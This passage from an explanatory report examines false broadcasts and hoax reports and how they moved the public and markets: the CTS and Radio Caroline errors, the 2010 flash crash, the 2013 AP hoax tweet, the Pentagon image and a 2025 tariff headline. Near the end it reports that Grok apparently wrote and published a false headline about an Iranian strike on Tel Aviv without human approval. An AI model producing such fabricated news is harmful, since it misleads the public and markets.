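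CTS apologised for "causing public panic", according to The Vibes' *Taiwan TV station apologises over false Chinese war blunder* (2022). It is unclear how much panic there was, but the regulator had received only seven complaints by 2 p.m. Some viewers may have been reassured because a missile attack and a major earthquake were unlikely to happen together, or because they saw nothing unusual on other channels or outside.

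The regulator sent inspectors that afternoon. CTS's chair, Tchen Yu-chiou, and its acting general manager, Chen Ya-ling, resigned, and the station punished two programme directors and five editors and producers, according to Hioe (2022). Chen also apologised on the evening news. In June the regulator fined CTS NT$1 million (about US$34,000), Focus Taiwan reported. The law allowed up to NT$2 million.

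Politicians from the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, called for CTS to lose its licence and for the regulator's chairman to resign, according to the Taipei Times (29 April 2022). They had a particular grievance because CTS had received the channel slot of CTi News, whose licence the regulator had declined to renew in 2020. In March 2020 the regulator had fined CTi NT$800,000 over a caption stating that Taiwan would go into lockdown in six days.

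The punishments did not stop the errors. The Control Yuan, the state watchdog over public bodies, counted seven caption mistakes at CTS between 20 April and 13 May, including one that called the premier the president. It censured the Ministry of Culture in November for poor supervision, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Resignations and fines give managers a reason to be careful, but they do not fix caption software or teach staff to check it.

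### Radio Caroline and the death of the King

Radio Caroline, a former pirate station, is now a British community station run by volunteers. At 2:05 p.m. on 19 May 2026 it interrupted a song and wrongly announced that King Charles III had died.

According to *The Barry Marsh Show* (2026), a decision by the UK broadcasting regulator Ofcom, the station played three recorded announcements. They said that the station had suspended its programmes as a mark of respect, that it would play suitable continuous music, and that the news media had confirmed the death. The national anthem followed, then a repeat of the announcement about music. Digital radio listeners then heard about 16 minutes of silence, while AM listeners heard continuous music.

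The station told Ofcom that a member of staff had found the three files while doing maintenance on the studio computer. The files came with "strict instructions" on when to use them, but the staff member played them out of curiosity. This cut off the presenter, Barry Marsh, who was streaming his programme from elsewhere, and put the announcements on air. The staff member stopped the files on realising what had happened, then "panicked and left the premises".

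The faults that followed made the announcement more convincing. Radio Caroline had just promised to suspend its programmes and play solemn music. When its stream failed, a listener might have taken the silence or the backup music for mourning, whereas a home page that stopped loading would at least have raised doubts.

Marsh did not know that he was off air and was not watching his phone. The station's director was monitoring the AM signal but was on a call when the announcements played, and afterwards noticed only that music had replaced the programme. An engineer was already investigating. Staff then discussed how and when to apologise, and at about 2:35 Marsh told listeners that the station had played "some information" in error because of a technical issue, but did not say what the information was.

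Ofcom ruled on 10 August that the station had broken two rules of the Broadcasting Code. Rule 5.1 requires news to be duly accurate, and Ofcom called the report a "very significant inaccuracy", made more believable by the repetition, the anthem and the claim that news media had confirmed the death. Rule 5.2 requires broadcasters to normally correct significant mistakes quickly, and Ofcom considered 30 minutes too long and the apology too vague.

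Radio Caroline argued that Ofcom had received only two complaints and that a volunteer station lacks the resources of larger broadcasters. Ofcom accepted that the broadcast was an accident but held the station responsible. The station could have named the false report and denied it in one sentence, which would not have required a larger broadcaster's resources.

The station has moved the files from the computer's desktop to an external drive and reminded staff of the procedures. Moving the files is the stronger measure because the instructions were already strict and the person who played the files was not trying to announce anything.

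### Keeping tests away from the live system

In Hawaii, at CTS and in NHK's 2019 drill, practice material and public broadcasts ran on the same equipment. Wiley said that alert software commonly puts tests behind a separate login or in a separate application, and may mark the test version with watermarks or colours. An officer logged in to a separate test system cannot send a public alert by choosing the wrong menu entry. CTS could have recorded its video with a separate caption system, so that nobody had to remember to restore a setting.

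Separating the test and live systems would have helped by making the Hawaii officer take an extra step, during which a colleague might have asked what he was doing. But if he believed the attack was real, he might still have logged out of the test system and into the live one.

A drill on separate equipment also cannot show that the live equipment works. Alaskan broadcasters told the FCC that some faults show up only in tests that use live event codes, the codes for real emergencies. In July 2018, three months after recommending that agencies separate tests from live alerts, the FCC made such public tests easier. *Amendment of Part 11 of the Commission’s Rules* (2018) allowed them up to twice a year without special permission, as long as the organisers tell the public in advance and coordinate with the emergency services.

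The two policies are compatible because they serve different purposes. Staff can practise their decisions on a closed system, even by surprise, and engineers can test the transmission chain with the public's knowledge. Hawaii's drill surprised officers while they were at a terminal that could send an alert to every phone in the state.

The wording of stored messages needs similar care. Hawaii's alert included the words "this is not a drill", NHK's flash cited a government warning, and Radio Caroline's recording said that news media had confirmed the death. Someone had written each of these assurances before there was anything to confirm. An organisation could leave them out of the stored version and require the sender to add the source and time of confirmation. This would take a few seconds in a real emergency, but an accidental release would lack the detail that makes it persuasive.

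### A correction written in advance

A prepared cancellation message needs to reach the same people through the same channel as the false one, and to say plainly what was wrong. Staff on duty must be able to send it without asking another organisation. In Hawaii, the cancel command reached only machines and the Twitter post reached only people who happened to look there, so neither corrected the alert for everyone who had received it.

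A prepared correction shortens only the delay after somebody notices the mistake. In Hawaii that was 37 of the 38 minutes, so a template could have saved most of them. CTS said it corrected its captions as soon as it found them, so a template would have saved almost no time there. The station needed somebody to watch its own broadcast. Radio Caroline needed both a template and somebody watching, because the one person who knew what had happened had left the building.

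A stored "all clear" can also go out by accident. If an agency sent one during a real attack, people would leave their shelters as the missile arrived, which would be worse than a false alarm. The all clear therefore also needs approval before release, and Hawaii's rule that two officers validate an alert could cover it without much delay. During Hawaii's false alarm, everyone in the room but one officer knew that the warning was false, so a second person to approve the correction would have been easy to find.

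## The 2010 flash crash and the 2013 hoax tweet from the Associated Press

A false missile alert does its harm by persuading people, who take minutes to react. Share prices can collapse faster than that, sometimes without any false report. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell 5 to 6 percent in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss over the next quarter of an hour. No news explained the fall or the recovery. The crash helps explain the AP hoax of 2013, because some of what happened after the hoax would probably have followed any burst of sudden selling.

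### How prices collapsed on 6 May 2010

The 2010 crash was a failure of liquidity, meaning that people could no longer easily buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much. Liquidity comes from the orders waiting in the market. If someone wants to sell 1,000 contracts and buyers are waiting to take 5,000 at close to the current price, the price barely moves. If buyers are waiting to take only 200 at that price, the seller must accept lower and lower prices for the other 800.

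Buyers were already scarce on the afternoon of the 2010 flash crash. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, blamed worsening economic news from Europe for the market's nervousness that day. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published a joint staff report on the crash on 1 October 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

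At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Regulators did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went.

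The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They also included arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market. The high-frequency traders soon tried to sell their contracts, and with few other buyers around, they sold them to one another. The regulators found that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, and because the mutual fund's program was following volume, it sold faster.

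Meanwhile the remaining buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level earlier in the day. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it does this to break up chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The software paused E-mini trading when a chain would have moved the price more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points.

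Some shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. CNNMoney estimated that US shares briefly lost $1 trillion in value.

### Was one seller to blame?

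Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit". The figures in the regulators' report also suggest that the sale was less decisive than headlines implied. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the pause began, and it sold the rest under the same rule while prices were rising.

The size of the sale still mattered because so few firms could absorb it. Using trading records for every account, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell, and they did not absorb the sale because buying and holding large amounts was never their business.

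Menkveld (2017), summarising work with Bart Yueshen, argues that arbitrage between the futures and a fund tracking the same index weakened. Arbitrageurs usually connect a large seller in one market with buyers in all the others. When they stop, the seller can reach only local buyers, and the price has to fall further. Menkveld's explanation still includes a large seller, but he puts more of the blame on the breakdown in arbitrage.

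Nanex, a firm that analyses market data, disputed the regulators' account. It argued that the mutual fund's program never sold aggressively and only posted offers for others to accept. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed, found that half of the program's orders were aggressive.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader based in London, on US charges that he had placed large sell orders he never meant to fill, to make others think the price was about to drop. The CFTC alleged that this had contributed directly to the crash, according to Nautilus. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this claim on the complete record of orders. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices, and thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They found the mutual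 fund explanation consistent with the data.

Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of some trades had been increasingly delayed since the crash began, so some traders may have been looking at stale prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The researchers called this evidence preliminary, and the pause may have allowed the data to catch up. The well-timed pause probably helped, but this one case is weak evidence that pauses end crashes in general.

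### The hoax tweet, minute by minute

On 23 April 2013, eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing, hackers took over the AP's Twitter account and posted, "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The account had 1.9 million followers, according to Reason's *Hacked AP Twitter Feed Causes Brief Stock Market Slump* (2013). The hoax also appeared on traders' Bloomberg terminals, which had begun showing selected tweets less than three weeks earlier, according to The New York Times' *Twitter Speaks, Markets Listen and Fears Rise* (2013).

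The times below come from Nanex, as Fortune reported them, and from *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). All are Eastern.

- 1:07 p.m.: the S&P 500 index stood at about 1,578, up about 1 percent on the day.
- 1:07:50: the hackers posted the tweet.
- 1:08:05: the first high-frequency trading firms reacted.
- 1:10: the index had fallen as low as 1,563.03, a drop of almost 1 percent.
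- About 1:13: the index was back where it had started.

Other accounts give slightly different times. Quartz's *Someone could have just made a ton of money* reports that the recovery was complete after seven minutes, and the AP put the tweet from its hijacked account at 1:08. By any of these accounts, the whole episode was shorter than the gap between Hawaii's false missile alert and the first official denial.

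The AP could deny the report quickly because the hackers had control of its Twitter account but not its newswire, which it used to tell subscribers about the hack. Jay Carney, the White House spokesman, told reporters that he had just been with the president, who was fine. Some traders had already checked for themselves. Jonathan Corpina, who worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, phoned a client near the White House, who said he was staring at the building and nothing was going on. Andrew Frankel, another broker, saw nothing about an explosion on the television screens.

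The famous $136.5 billion estimate of the hoax's damage measures a momentary fall in the paper value of shares, most of which nobody sold. International Business Times explained that Reuters applied the S&P 500's 0.93 percent fall to the total value of the companies in the index, about $14.6 trillion. Buyers gained what people lost by selling near the bottom, and the futures exchange cancelled no trades over the hoax. Eric Hunsader, the founder of Nanex, told Fortune that nobody gets killed in such small crashes "but there are a lot of paper cuts".

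The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that had attacked the accounts of other Western news organisations, claimed responsibility. Nobody had confirmed the claim, according to the AP's story in the Press Herald. The hackers could have made money by betting on a market fall before posting. The CFTC examined trading in 28 futures contracts in the five minutes before and after the hack, looking for people who had profited.

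### Did programs read the tweet?

Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, a Wall Street Journal article published two weeks later, treated it as fact that a program searching for combinations of words like "explosion" and "White House" started the selling. Programmers told him that a small firm could build such a program, and one thought a computer science student could write it in less than a day. But regulators had not identified the firm, and the evidence that a news-reading program was responsible consisted of the speed of the fall and experts' views of what was likely.

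Hunsader thought people made the first trades, because news-reading programs normally act within milliseconds and none of the fast firms traded for 15 seconds. Rich Brown, who ran the Thomson Reuters business that sold machine-readable news, had "no doubt" that humans were reacting. Brown had a commercial reason to say so, but Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* supports him. It reports that his service excluded Twitter because it contained too much noise, so programs that relied on that feed never received the hoax.

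The 15-second delay is less conclusive than Hunsader suggested. A crude program that collected tweets every few seconds, or waited for a certain number of retweets, could easily take that long. A person at a Bloomberg terminal could also read twelve words and sell in that time. The delay makes it less likely that the most sophisticated programs started the selling, but a crude one could have.

Rogow's best evidence concerns the firms that did not sell. Their programs checked the tweet against other verified sources, the location of related tweets and movements in the wider market. Nothing confirmed the report, and automatic switches kept the firms from selling. So some firms had programs that read Twitter in April 2013, and at least some of those programs handled the hoax better than many people did. Rick Fier, a trader who bought while prices were falling, insisted that "no human believed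 the story", but that was only his own view.

Accounts agree much more about what happened next than about who sold first. Programs that follow prices joined in, stop-loss orders added to the selling, and programs cancelled their orders to buy. Corpina called this a "snowball effect". Hunsader said that 20 percent of the market's trading volume vanished in 20 seconds, a faster drop than in 2010. None of these programs needed the text of the tweet, and they would have reacted to the same burst of selling if a mutual fund had caused it.

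The AP may well have been right when it reported that most of the sellers were computers, but that figure would include price-following programs, so it cannot show that any computer had read the news. Most likely, a mixture of people and a few simple programs began the selling, though that mixture is a guess, and price-following programs and a lack of buyers caused most of the remaining fall. Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, argue that causal claims are difficult because trading firms keep their algorithms secret.

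Kirilenko and colleagues could describe what high-frequency traders did in 2010 because the CFTC had records of every trade by account. The agency presumably had the same records for the futures it examined in 2013, so it could have done a similar analysis, but it does not appear to have published one. At a public meeting a week after the hoax, its chairman, Gary Gensler, said that the episode showed the need to look at rules for automated trading, according to Miedema's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*.

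Whether programs or people started the 2013 fall matters for prevention. If a news-reading program started it, the owner could fix the program by requiring confirmation from a second source that isn't just repeating the first. If people started it, better programs would have changed little. Language models add a further complication, because an AI trading agent can weigh whether a report is plausible, while a keyword program can only match its words.

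### Would a circuit breaker have stopped it?

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far. The United States introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. They now have three thresholds, based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

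The flash crash did not reach the thresholds for a market-wide trading halt, so regulators added limits for single shares. From June 2010, a share that moved 10 percent within five minutes generally stopped trading for five minutes. This could not prevent a trade at an absurd price, because the halt began only after the price had moved. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. It forbids trades outside a band around the share's average price over the past five minutes, which would have prevented the one-cent sales of Accenture shares during the flash crash. For most shares in the S&P 500 the band is 5 percent either way, and it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

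The exchanges were still phasing in the new system when the hoax appeared. Neither version would have made a difference, because Exxon Mobil, Apple, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft each lost about 1 percent, far short of the 5 and 10 percent thresholds.

The market-wide rule was even further from triggering than a 1 percent fall suggests, because it measures declines from the previous close. The S&P 500 had been up about 1 percent that day, from a previous close of about 1,563. Its lowest point after the tweet was 1,563.03, so by the rule's measure it had not fallen. The hoax moved the index 15 points, but reaching the 7 percent level would have taken a drop of about 124 points from where it stood when the hackers posted, to about 1,454.

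Lower circuit-breaker thresholds would catch more hoaxes, but they would also halt trading on many ordinary days, since a 1 percent move is common. Halts prevent investors who need to sell from doing so, and some might rush to sell before a halt they could see coming. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the market-wide breakers after the severe falls of March 2020, concluded that they had worked as intended, and recommended keeping the levels.

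Still, a trading pause could help more after a false report than after an ordinary fall, because a false report is often denied soon afterward. Anyone who sold at 1:10 p.m. would have benefited from a few minutes without trading. But the pause helps only if the denial arrives before trading resumes. The AP and the White House denied the report within minutes because the president was in the building and reporters could ask his spokesman. A 15-minute halt would help less after a false report of an attack on a distant border, which could take longer to disprove.

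The futures exchange's own pause is a different kind of limit because it responds to sudden gaps. In 2010 the E-mini fell 12.75 points in half a second. Charts in Brown's *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)* show that in 2013 it fell about 16 points over two to three minutes. A slower fall of similar size is much less likely to trigger the pause.

### The Pentagon image of May 2023

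On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture that seemed to show smoke rising near the Pentagon, probably made with an AI image generator, spread from Facebook to Twitter. Accounts with millions of followers, including those of Russia's RT and the financial site ZeroHedge, shared it, according to The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*. The fire department in Arlington, where the Pentagon stands, confirmed that there had been no explosion.

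Just after 10 a.m. the S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3 percent, then quickly rebounded. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) called it possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. Snopes, a fact-checking site, cited a fall of 0.26 percent four minutes after one prominent user posted the claim, but wrote only that the picture "may have" caused it. That caution is sensible, because an index can move by a quarter of a percent on a quiet morning for no obvious reason.

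A post by The Kobeissi Letter, a markets newsletter, gave a much larger figure, claiming that the index fell 30 points and that the image caused a "$500 billion market cap swing" (reproduced in AI Incident Database, 2023). The index stood at nearly 4,200 that day, so a 30-point fall would be 0.7 percent, or roughly $250 billion for companies then worth about $35 trillion in total. The post seems to reach $500 billion by counting the fall and the rebound separately. If the index fell 0.3 percent, that was about 13 points, the paper loss at the bottom was nearer $100 billion, and the percentage fall was about a third of the one in 2013.

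The comparison suggests that the source mattered more than the technology. The 2013 hoax was one line of text that anyone could have typed, but it came from the AP's own account. The Pentagon picture looked like visual evidence, but it came from accounts that traders had less reason to trust, and experts found signs of AI generation in it. Traders had also lived through the AP hoax by 2023, which may have made them slower to sell on a social media report. One comparison cannot separate these explanations, and a better picture posted from a hijacked news account might do more damage than either hoax did.

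News outlets outside the United States quickly picked up the Pentagon claim, according to an AP fact check carried by MarketBeat (2023). American traders were less likely to be watching those outlets than the newsrooms that in April 2025 relayed a false headline about a pause in US tariffs.

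## The false tariff-pause headline of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from all of America's trading partners, and share prices fell for days. On the morning of Monday 7 April a false headline about a pause in the tariffs spread among traders, and US shares gained about $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. They lost that gain within the next half hour.

The headline falsely reported that a crisis was easing, so strictly it falls outside the definition of a false signal. But it passed through the same kinds of newsrooms and trading programs that would handle a headline about a war.

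### From a television answer to a Reuters story

At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, Brian Kilmeade of Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett answered that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide", and added that more than 50 countries were negotiating. More than an hour and a half later, the headline "HASSETT: TRUMP IS CONSIDERING A 90-DAY PAUSE IN TARIFFS" appeared on X, with China excluded from the pause.

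The times below come from Czopek's (2025) PolitiFact fact check, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, and from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which relays a reconstruction by The Wall Street Journal.

| Time (a.m.) | What happened | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| 10:08–10:09 | Share prices begin to climb | Unknown |
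| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with about 700 followers, posts the headline | "Trading desks", by its own later account |
| 10:12 | T3 Live, another X account, posts it | Unknown |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous X account with about 850,000 followers, posts it | The T3 post and the rise in prices |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear | Its own failure to find one |
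| 10:15 | An anchor on CNBC, the financial television channel, reads the claim aloud | Undisclosed |
| 10:18 | CNBC puts it in an on-screen banner | An employee's mistaken belief that it was confirmed |
| 10:20 | Reuters publishes it | CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls it "fake news" | The White House press secretary |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it | The White House |

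The Walter Bloomberg account then deleted its post. Reuters replaced its story with a withdrawal notice that stated the claim, attributed it to CNBC and included the White House's denial. The notice was much clearer than the apologies that followed most of the earlier mistakes.

CNBC and Reuters may have prolonged the rally or brought in late buyers, but they cannot have started it. The person behind Walter Bloomberg told The Wall Street Journal that the market was already up 4.5 percent when they decided to post, two minutes before the CNBC anchor spoke. The $2.4 trillion gain was complete by 10:18, when the banner appeared, and Reuters published two minutes later. David Gilmour of Mediaite, whom Poynter quoted, blamed CNBC's broadcast for sending shares up, but the times don't fit that well.

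### Why the counts of the swing differ

Dow Jones Market Data calculated that the S&P 500 index gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41. The companies in the index were worth a little over $40 trillion that morning, so the gain was nearly 6 percent. The AP hoax of 2013 moved the same index by less than 1 percent.

Other outlets gave different figures:

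- Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* described an 8 percent swing in about 30 minutes.
- Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause sends markets*, put the S&P 500's rise at over 7 percent.
- Daily Dot reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 5 percent in seven minutes.
- Jones (2025), in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock*, had the Dow going from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, and then to a loss of 629.

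Most of these figures are compatible because they cover different indexes and periods. The S&P 500 opened 4.7 percent below Friday's close and peaked 3.4 percent above it, a swing of about 8 percent that includes any recovery between the opening and 10:08. Gilmour's "8% in seconds" is harder to defend, since the rise took about ten minutes. As with the AP hoax, the dollar figures are changes in paper value, and the S&P 500 closed only 0.2 percent down.

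### Where did the headline begin?

Nobody has established who wrote the headline. Hammer Capital was the first to post it among the accounts reporters have found, but Czopek reports that it later described its post as "regurgitating" a headline that trading desks had begun to circulate at 10:09. Hammer Capital would not elaborate, according to NPR.

Prices began to rise two or three minutes before Hammer Capital's post, which supports its story, as does the claim by Walter Bloomberg's owner to have seen the headline at 10:09. But both had a reason to say they had copied someone else. Walter Bloomberg's owner also said they saw the headline on X, where nobody has found a post earlier than 10:11. An earlier post that was later deleted could explain this, or the owner could have misremembered a private chat among traders.

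Prices may also have risen first for some other reason, and somebody may then have stretched Hassett's answer into an explanation. That seems less likely, because a rise of several percent in four minutes without any news would be extraordinary even that week. Axios attributed the headline to one person's misreading of Hassett, but no one has named the person, and AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) called the origin unclear. A deliberate hoax also fits the known facts. Hammer Capital's post added "Mother of all squeezes incoming". A squeeze is a sharp price rise that forces people who had bet on a fall to buy. The remark could have come from someone planning to profit or from an excited bystander.

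Regulators could probably narrow down who bought at 10:08 from trading records, which they also used after the 2010 flash crash, but they do not appear to have published anything on this.

### One claim that looked like several

By 10:21 a trader could have seen the headline on three X accounts, heard it on CNBC, read it in CNBC's banner and found it on Reuters. The story looked well confirmed, although until the White House replied, nobody in the chain had confirmed it with Hassett or anyone else in the administration. Each outlet or account was repeating another or relying on something it would not name.

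The Walter Bloomberg account cited a story that it had helped to create. When somebody asked for its source, it answered "Reuters". Reuters had published seven minutes after the account did and had relied on CNBC, whose analysts, according to NPR, had started talking about a pause because of the account's post.

Reuters credited CNBC, so a careful reader could tell that its report relied on CNBC's. Crediting another outlet is honest, but it doesn't verify the claim, and the credit is easily lost as a headline spreads. Reports from two outlets are stronger evidence than one only if each outlet has checked the claim itself.

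Rising prices also made the false headline seem credible. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account looked for it on the main newswires and found nothing, which should have counted against it, but posted it anyway, having "deemed the headline reliable" because the market was rising. Meanwhile, CNBC's anchors were trying to explain a sudden rally, and the headline explained it. Using prices this way makes some sense, because real news often moves a market before it reaches a website. But a rising price shows only that somebody is buying, and the buyers may have read the same false headline.

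The headline's appearance also made it more believable. The Walter Bloomberg account usually copies headlines from Bloomberg's terminals, in the same capital letters, but has no connection with the company. Several of the accounts had blue check marks, which X now sells to subscribers. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that this change to verification makes it harder to know whom to trust.

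### How CNBC's check failed

On CNBC, Carl Quintanilla told viewers that "apparently" Hassett had been saying Trump would consider a tariff pause, and his colleague David Faber said they would try to find out where the report came from. While staff were still trying to verify it, an employee who mistakenly believed they had succeeded added the headline to the banner. CNBC later said it had "aired unconfirmed information in a banner".

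So CNBC had a release gate, and an employee let the item through in good faith. What was missing was probably a record of who had confirmed the claim and when. If the banner software had required one, the employee would have had no name to enter. A quicker remedy would have been to put "UNCONFIRMED" in front of the headline. Quintanilla had qualified the claim on air with "apparently", but the banner left that word out, and a banner stays on the screen after the anchor has finished the sentence.

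Jane Kirtley, a professor of media ethics and law, told Czopek that the newsrooms should have got a response from the White House before publishing. That would have meant waiting about 18 minutes after the anchor spoke, a long time for a financial channel during the biggest rally of the year. Checking the interview itself would have been faster, since it had aired on national television that morning and a clip soon circulated on X. ForexLive was able to publish its warning a minute after Walter Bloomberg's post.

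### When a false report is believable

On 9 April, two days after the White House had dismissed the idea as "fake news", Trump announced a 90-day delay to some of the tariffs for all countries except China, almost exactly as the headline had described. Czopek found no credible report that the administration had publicly considered a pause before then, though this doesn't rule out private discussions. Like Bloomberg's headline about Ukraine, the report was false when it appeared but matched events soon afterwards.

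The tariff headline was plausible, unlike the Dow Jones test item of 2017, which gave an absurd price for Apple. The billionaire Bill Ackman, a Trump supporter, had been demanding a pause, Hassett had answered a question about one, and Trump could order it at any time. Checking the claim's source was the only way to catch the error.

A believable report can also move prices when most traders doubt it. Suppose a real pause would lift shares by 8 percent, and a trader thinks there is an even chance the headline is true. Ignoring risk, shares are then worth about 4 percent more to that trader, who has a reason to buy immediately and check the report later. However carefully traders judge plausibility, only better information about the source removes this incentive, and it has to arrive within minutes.

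Denials also become less convincing, because traders who remember April 2025 know that the White House can deny a policy change and then make it within two days.

### The deleted tanker post of March 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 came from the X account of the US energy secretary, Chris Wright. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, and tankers had almost stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Gulf that carries about a fifth of the world's oil. At about 1:02 p.m. Eastern time on 10 March, the account carried a false post that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait, according to Al Jazeera's *White House denies US military escorted tanker in Hormuz after deleted post* (2026).

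US crude oil had fallen below $80 a barrel by 1:26 p.m. It had settled at $94.77 the day before, according to Newsquawk's *CRUDE WRAP* (2026). It fell as low as $76.73 that day, down 19 percent, and Brent, the international benchmark, fell 18 percent to $81.16. US crude recovered to more than $85 after the denials, according to Oninvest's *WTI crude oil down 19%, Brent below $82* (2026).

The post caused only part of the 19 percent fall in oil prices, though many accounts credit it with all of it. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the post "intensified" a plunge already under way (quoted in This is Not Cool's *Gang that Can't Tweet Strait*, 2026). Trump had hinted the day before that the war might end soon. US crude still settled 12 percent down, just above $83, after the post was gone, according to Bloomberg's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026).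 The rebound of about $8 from the day's low is a better but still rough guide to the post's effect. The often-repeated loss of $84 million in ten minutes, a headline figure in Roytburg's *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (2026), is the fall in value of a single fund tied to oil futures.

The post disappeared within minutes by most accounts, and within half an hour by Al Jazeera's. No explanation was given, so traders had to guess whether the claim was wrong or secret. By then other outlets had repeated it. Bloomberg reported the escort based on Wright's post and later updated its article, according to Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker*. *Crude Sinks To $79 As US Navy Escorts Oil Tanker* (Cingari, 2026), a Benzinga story time-stamped 1:45 p.m., called it the "first confirmed" commercial passage of the war and cited a drop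 in Iranian drone attacks as a sign that more escorts might follow. The drop may have been real, but citing it made an unconfirmed claim look better supported than it was.

Unlike the tariff headline, this claim came from a genuine official account, so checking the account would have reassured a cautious trader. Checking with the Pentagon, which oversees the Navy, would have been more useful. General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, had said earlier that day that the military was only starting to assess whether it could escort tankers, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). Jennifer Griffin of Fox News asked her military sources and reported that the claim was untrue. The White House denied it at a briefing that afternoon.

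The Energy Department blamed its staff for captioning a video clip incorrectly. Two days later Wright apologised and promised to approve the department's posts personally, according to NOTUS's *Chris Wright Says He'll Personally Review All DOE Communications*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, instead accused American officials of posting fake news to manipulate markets. Russian officials had also viewed Bloomberg's 2022 mistake as deliberate, but the United States and Iran were already at war. The escort claim also eventually came true, as American escorts were operating by the summer.

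Other reports moved oil that spring, though the evidence is thinner. In late May, Iranian state television reported that Tehran had committed to restoring shipping through the strait to pre-war levels within a month of any interim deal. According to *The Fabrication Trade*, a commentary by the broker Axiory, oil fell more than 5 percent that day and the White House called the report a "complete fabrication". The White House was a party to the negotiations, so its denial doesn't settle whether the report was false.

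Traders did adapt. Axios' *Oil markets are tuning out Trump's "truths"* (2026) tracked 269 of Trump's posts about Iran or the strait between 28 February and 19 August. Oil futures moved by an average of 0.73 percent in the five minutes after a post, or after the next market opening, compared with 0.2 percent in an ordinary five-minute period. The effect shrank as the war went on. Ben Cahill, an oil analyst, said the market had overreacted early on and then learned that the posts did not match what was happening to shipments. This protects traders from false posts but may also make them slow to believe true ones.

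## News headlines written by AI: Grok and Apple's notification summaries

People passed the false tariff headline along, and any of them could have checked it. A year earlier, on 4 April 2024, software on X turned a rumour into the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", apparently without anyone approving it. The headline appeared on the site's home page, but Iran had not attacked. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had apparently written it.

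### How X's trending page reported an attack on Tel Aviv

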